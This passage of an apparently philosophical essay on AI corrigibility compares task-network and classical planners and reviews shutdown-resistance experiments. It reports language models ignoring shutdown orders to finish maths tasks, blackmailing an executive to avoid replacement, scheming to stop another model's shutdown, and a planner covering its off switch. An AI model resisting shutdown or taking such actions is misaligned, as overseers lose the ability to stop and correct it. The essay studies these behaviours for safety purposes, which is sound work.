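The material efficacy condition, the decision rule and the claims about training are not in *Life and Action*. Thompson does not require that keeping one promise cause people to keep more, and the second half of the decision rule fits badly with what he says about promising. The woman who drives her neighbour to the station does so because she promised, whereas Grietzer's agent also gives a little weight to how much promise-keeping will follow. If Thompson is right that people who act for the benefits of a practice merely simulate it, this extra weight is at best harmless, as Laitinen thinks such thoughts can be. An agent closer to Thompson's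 account would give no weight to such effects, so it would never lie to be more honest later, but it would also do nothing to keep itself honest.

They also differ on how far practices change. Testa criticizes Thompson for treating a practice as "one and the same, unchanged" through all the acts that express it, when individuals often transform a practice by taking part in it. Grietzer is closer to MacIntyre here. He thinks the norms of mathematics are partly *defined* by how they develop as mathematicians try to do excellent work. Bernacchio and Sinnicks, in *Practice Reason and the Good*, similarly draw attention to the conflicts and innovations through which a practice's standards emerge. This view is attractive for mathematics but riskier for corrigibility, because an overseer would not want an AI to develop the standard of corrigibility through its own best efforts unless she could correct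 those efforts too.

The theory of appropriateness is another recent attempt to explain behaviour without final goals. It treats much of human thought and social behaviour as pattern completion, based on what people have learned from their culture about what is appropriate in a given situation. A passenger who waits for others to leave the train before boarding need not be doing so to promote any goal. The theory is more definite than Thompson's about the mechanism that produces behaviour. It also sets a lower bar for a practice than Grietzer does, because an appropriate act need not be good or lead to more appropriate acts. An AI that worked this way might stop when asked because that is the customary response. But people have had little time to settle how a machine should respond when someone wants to switch it off, and many of their stories about this depict machines that refuse.

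## What task-based planners and interrupted language models show

The agents of Thompson's form discussed so far have been imaginary. But engineers have been writing planners, programs that work out a series of actions in advance, since the early decades of AI research. One kind of planner chooses its steps in much the way that Thompson explains the steps of an action.

### Planning an omelette in two ways

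A classical planner starts from a goal state. The engineer describes how things are now, how they should be at the end and what the robot can do, and the planner searches for any series of actions that leads from the first state to the second. Suppose that the kitchen robot has four actions:

| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Break the eggs | There are eggs | There are eggs in the bowl |
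| Beat the eggs | There are eggs in the bowl | There is a mixture in the bowl |
| Fry the mixture | There is a mixture in the bowl | There is an omelette on the table |
| Take the neighbour's omelette | The neighbour has an omelette | There is an omelette on the table |

A robot whose goal is an omelette on the table can break, beat and fry the eggs, or it can take the neighbour's omelette. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose the theft. The engineer could add to the goal that the neighbour should still have her omelette, but would then have to think in advance of everything else the robot should leave alone.

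A hierarchical task network planner starts from a task, such as making an omelette, and a set of methods for breaking tasks into subtasks. One method for making an omelette might be to break the eggs, beat them and fry the mixture. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only actions the robot can carry out directly are left. Taking the neighbour's omelette would also put an omelette on the table, and the robot may be able to do it, but it never enters the plan because no method for making an omelette contains that step.

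The finished plan looks like the tree of the friend's actions in the kitchen. We can explain why the robot is breaking the eggs by naming the task above that step, and the planner added the step because of that same task. So the explanation matches how the machine chose the step. Task networks are older than *Life and Action*, and Thompson does not discuss planners, so neither source endorses this comparison. Still, it suggests that wider tasks can determine what a machine does, at least in a setting as simple as a small kitchen.

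The two planners also treat an off switch differently. Suppose the neighbour has no omelette today, and someone will switch the robot off before it starts frying unless it first covers the switch. If the classical planner's description of the kitchen includes these facts and lists covering the switch as an action, every successful plan will contain that action. The task network planner has no method that includes covering a switch, so it will find no plan. Its preparatory actions are limited to those that someone wrote into its methods, and this limit will also keep the robot from buying eggs if no method includes that.

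### What task networks can express

Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in "HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity" (1994) that task networks are strictly more expressive than classical planning in the style of STRIPS, an early planner. Task networks can represent every classical planning problem, as well as some problems that classical planning cannot.

The difference lies in which sets of plans each kind of problem can pick out. Suppose we want a robot to dirty some number of bowls and then wash exactly that many. We can give it a task called "bowl work" and two methods for it:

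- Do nothing.
- Dirty a bowl, do some bowl work, then wash a bowl.

Using the second method *n* times and then the first produces *n* dirtyings followed by *n* washings, for any *n*. No classical problem with a finite number of states has exactly these plans as its solutions. With only *k* states, two different numbers of dirtied bowls must lead to the same state by the *k*th bowl, and any washings that complete the plan for one number would also complete it for the other. A task network can therefore impose a pattern on the whole plan, whereas a classical goal constrains only where the plan ends. Similarly, on Thompson's account, the whole action determines what belongs in it.

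The other half of the result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that task networks are safe. To turn the classical omelette problem into a task network problem, we can give the planner the task "get an omelette" and two methods:

- If there is an omelette on the table, do nothing.
- Do any action that is possible now, then get an omelette.

The planner will now consider every possible series of actions, including the theft. Each step still belongs to a wider task, but the tasks no longer rule anything out.

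Engineers can write all the methods when the job is small. Nobody could write them all for curing cancer, so a useful system would have to invent some of its own. If it tries out new methods and keeps those that most often produce a cure, it is searching over outcomes again, this time to choose methods rather than single actions. A method such as "Before a long job, make sure nobody can interrupt it" might do very well in that search. People could inspect each new method before the system used it, but they would have to foresee its consequences.

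### If the outcome were certain anyway

Most AI systems do not come with a list of methods, so we need another way to tell what they are acting for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of the intention *with which* an agent acts, one of the three uses of "intention" that Anscombe's readers distinguish. Roughly, an agent did something in order to cause an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the outcome too.

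For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and he would not do so if the insurers were going to pay him regardless. The fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knew it would, but he did not intend it, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

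In a simplified form of their mathematics, let *U*(*a*) be the expected value of doing *a*. Let *U*(*b*; *o*) be the expected value of doing *b* instead, when we fix the outcome *o* to turn out as it would have if the agent had done *a*. The agent did *a* in order to cause *o* if:

*U*(*b*; *o*) ≥ *U*(*a*)

In the earlier report example, blocking the overseer's order was worth 0.90 to the AI, and complying was worth 0.60. Suppose the report had the same 0.95 chance of being finished whether the AI blocked the order or complied. Complying would then be worth 0.95, because the AI would avoid the 0.05 it loses by blocking. Since the AI would then do better by complying, in the original example it blocks *in order to* get the report finished.

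The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and that none of these alone would have been enough. Suppose that any two would have been. If one benefit were certain anyway, she would still give to get the other two. If two were certain, she would keep her money, because the third alone is not worth it. Under the definition, she intends every outcome that belongs to a set just large enough that guaranteeing the whole set would change her choice. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends them all. The charity's newsletter, which she receives but does not care about, belongs to no such set, so she does not intend to get it. The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that resists being switched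 off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

This definition relies on the agent's utilities and beliefs, which an outsider may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which we fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to an AI that other researchers had trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put the coin right in front of the AI, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. An AI trained with coins in many places changed course.

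This gives us a test for the cook. We tell her that a courier will bring an omelette whatever she does, and see whether she keeps cooking. If she stops, she was cooking at least partly to have an omelette. If she continues, that goal was not enough to explain her cooking. She may have wanted to *make* one, or she may have been trying to impress her flatmate.

Neither answer tells us whether she would stop if someone called off the cooking. For an AI, we need to ask both questions:

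| | Stops when someone calls off the task | Carries on when someone calls off the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops if the result is certain anyway** | Wants the result only while the overseer wants it | Promotes the outcome |
| **Carries on if the result is certain anyway** | Does the task itself, for as long as the overseer wants it done | Insists on finishing the task itself |

These readings are the most natural, though others are possible. The hope about agents of Thompson's form concerns the left-hand column, and either kind of agent there would suit an overseer.

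The test works only if we make the agent believe that the outcome is certain and change nothing else. Ward and colleagues found a case in which this is doubtful. They asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful.

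### Telling a model to stop halfway

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what language models do when a shutdown threatens to interrupt their work. As Thorstad describes the study, they asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, reports that the whole study included more than 100,000 trials.

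No one had told the models in this first version to allow the shutdown, so it is not very surprising that many finished their work. The researchers then told the models, in the user's message, to comply with a shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the instruction took priority over literally any other.

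Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, but this depends on where the instruction appears. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved it to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* found that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted 23.4 per cent of the time under such an instruction. Thorstad's other reasons for caution are better. The study used a single task, and nothing harmful would have happened if the models had finished it.

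A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied what they told it, running 1,000 trials each time:

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
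| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

These figures can't be compared directly with Palisade's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. A model that first tried to submit the answers it already had would fail on their measure but not on Palisade's. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave o3 and o4-mini the clearest instructions, neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials.

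The BlueDot project repeated part of this work during a one-week sprint in December 2025, using Palisade's code and o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. This supports DeepMind's result for one model, though no resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Even the 1,000 trials with Gemini would not rule out a rate of about 0.3 per cent, which could matter to a company that stops its AI systems thousands of times a day.

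### Unfinished work or unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to unclear instructions. The user has asked the model to finish the maths and to let itself be shut down, and it cannot do both. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a warning, it wrote in its reasoning of needing to finish the task, or at least not to lose the work it had done.

Unclear instructions cannot fully explain why the models err towards carrying on, because a model that was unsure which of two instructions mattered more might just as easily have shut down. The unfinished maths gives the model a reason to carry on, and the unclear instructions leave it free to act on that reason. A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly suggested that a model may see that staying on is useful for its goal but give more weight to an explicit order.

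Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran something close to the guaranteed-outcome test. They restored the original instructions but asked the model to shut down only after it had handed in its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini in all 500 of theirs. The models did not resist once the result was secure, which suggests that they had resisted earlier in order to secure it. A closer test would interrupt a model halfway and tell it that another system was certain to finish the maths. If the model still resisted, it would look more like an agent that insists on finishing the task itself.

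Many of the models may also have misunderstood what the shutdown message was. Another commenter objected that the original instructions were clear enough, because if someone tells you to take a maths quiz, and to let go of your pen if anyone tries to take it, you wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the model's situation is more like being in an escape room and finding the key to the next door, just as a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. You might well assume that getting round the announcement is part of the game.

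Gemini's written reasoning supports this comparison. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the failures without a warning (roughly 307 of 930) and 89 per cent of those with one (roughly 142 of 160). The warning therefore reduced the failures that didn't mention a challenge from about 623 to about 18, while nearly half of those that did mention one remained. In these remaining cases, the models resemble the taxi driver who finds the road closed and looks for another route. They had read the order to stop, but treated it as an obstacle to the task instead of ending the task.

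### When someone cancels the task

A larger study tested models on more realistic work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted an order to stop and asked seven recent models to continue from that point. The models could stop, refuse, ask for a delay or check that the order came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recordings of developers' real conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on the second set, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

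One of the six orders told the model that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. This order produced the fewest failures in all three settings. In the developers' conversations, the models failed to comply with it 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. The message removed the reason for continuing without telling the model to stop, as the passenger did when she told the taxi driver that her flight was off.

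We would expect this from an agent of Thompson's form, but also from many outcome promoters. An AI that cared only about getting its changes into the program would also give up once it learned that nobody would use them. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to cancel the task while leaving the result achievable. The pattern also varied with the set-up. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking who had sent the order, an emergency halt from a human overseer produced the fewest failures.

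Without this check, Qwen's failure rate on the second set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. The researchers also hid false orders to stop in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 such orders, and Qwen obeyed none. A model needs some way to tell who is entitled to stop it, just as a taxi driver should let a passenger call off her ride but not a stranger shouting from the pavement. But some models checked an order, learned that it was genuine and still did not stop.

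The study tested only what models do after an order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would count as perfectly compliant. By that measure, the taxi driver who jams his passenger's phone would also be compliant.

### Whether the models want to survive

All of the results so far can be explained without a wish to survive. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced, its compliance did not fall. They claim only that clear instructions were enough to override any such wish, and do not claim to have ruled it out.

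The results of another experiment are harder to attribute to unfinished work. Anthropic placed models in a simulated company and told them that they would soon be replaced. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. A commenter on DeepMind's post cites a version in which most models still resorted to blackmail, even though they had no explicit goal and the company described the replacement as having exactly the same priorities.

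That version also resembles the guaranteed-outcome test. If a model cared only that *something* should pursue its priorities, a replacement that shared them should have satisfied it. But some models did not believe that the replacement shared them, so for those models the outcome was not certain. One objected that this "cannot be verified". Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

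Models also sometimes protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash prevented another model's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had worked together well before. One of the researchers told Fortune that their prompts did not stress finishing a task, whereas a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt emphasised their goals. Protecting another model is neither finishing one's own work nor preserving oneself, so the Gemini result fits neither explanation.

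The disagreement over DeepMind's post was partly about how much a lasting wish to survive would matter. One of the researchers distinguished a model that adopts whatever goal its instructions contain from one that keeps its own goal across conversations. He considered the first much safer, because people could always instruct it to prioritise their approval. His critic answered that a model might conclude in each new conversation that staying on is useful for its current task. The critic is right that a model with no lasting goal could still be hard to stop. But for now the results with clear instructions support the researcher's view, at least where someone has foreseen the conflict and told the model what to do about it.

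### What a model's stated reason shows

Anscombe's question "Why?" looks for the agent's own answer, and a language model can always produce one. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that appeared in replies from models that had failed to stop. Some of the categories were:

| Stated reason | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks | Developers' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
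| The order looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Biyani and colleagues warn that these labels do not establish a model's underlying motivation. In the first set, more than half of the replies gave no reason. The stated reasons also don't show whether a model is an agent of Thompson's form. When Kimi K3 was told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". We could rephrase this as a naive explanation, that it was applying the fix because it was completing the task, but an outcome promoter trying to get the program fixed could have written the same words.

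Stated reasons can still suggest what to test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw concern about the maths in Gemini's reasoning, so they told it that shutdown mattered more, and its behaviour changed. Ward and colleagues also found stated reasons that matched behaviour. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" and explained that he would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get him to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once he had, as its stated reason implied it should.

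Investigators also use such reasoning after real incidents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined it in its August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. When investigators can repeat the situation, they can also check the reasons a model gives. If a model writes that it is carrying on because its work is nearly finished, they can rerun the conversation, tell it that the finished work has already been handed in, and see whether it stops.
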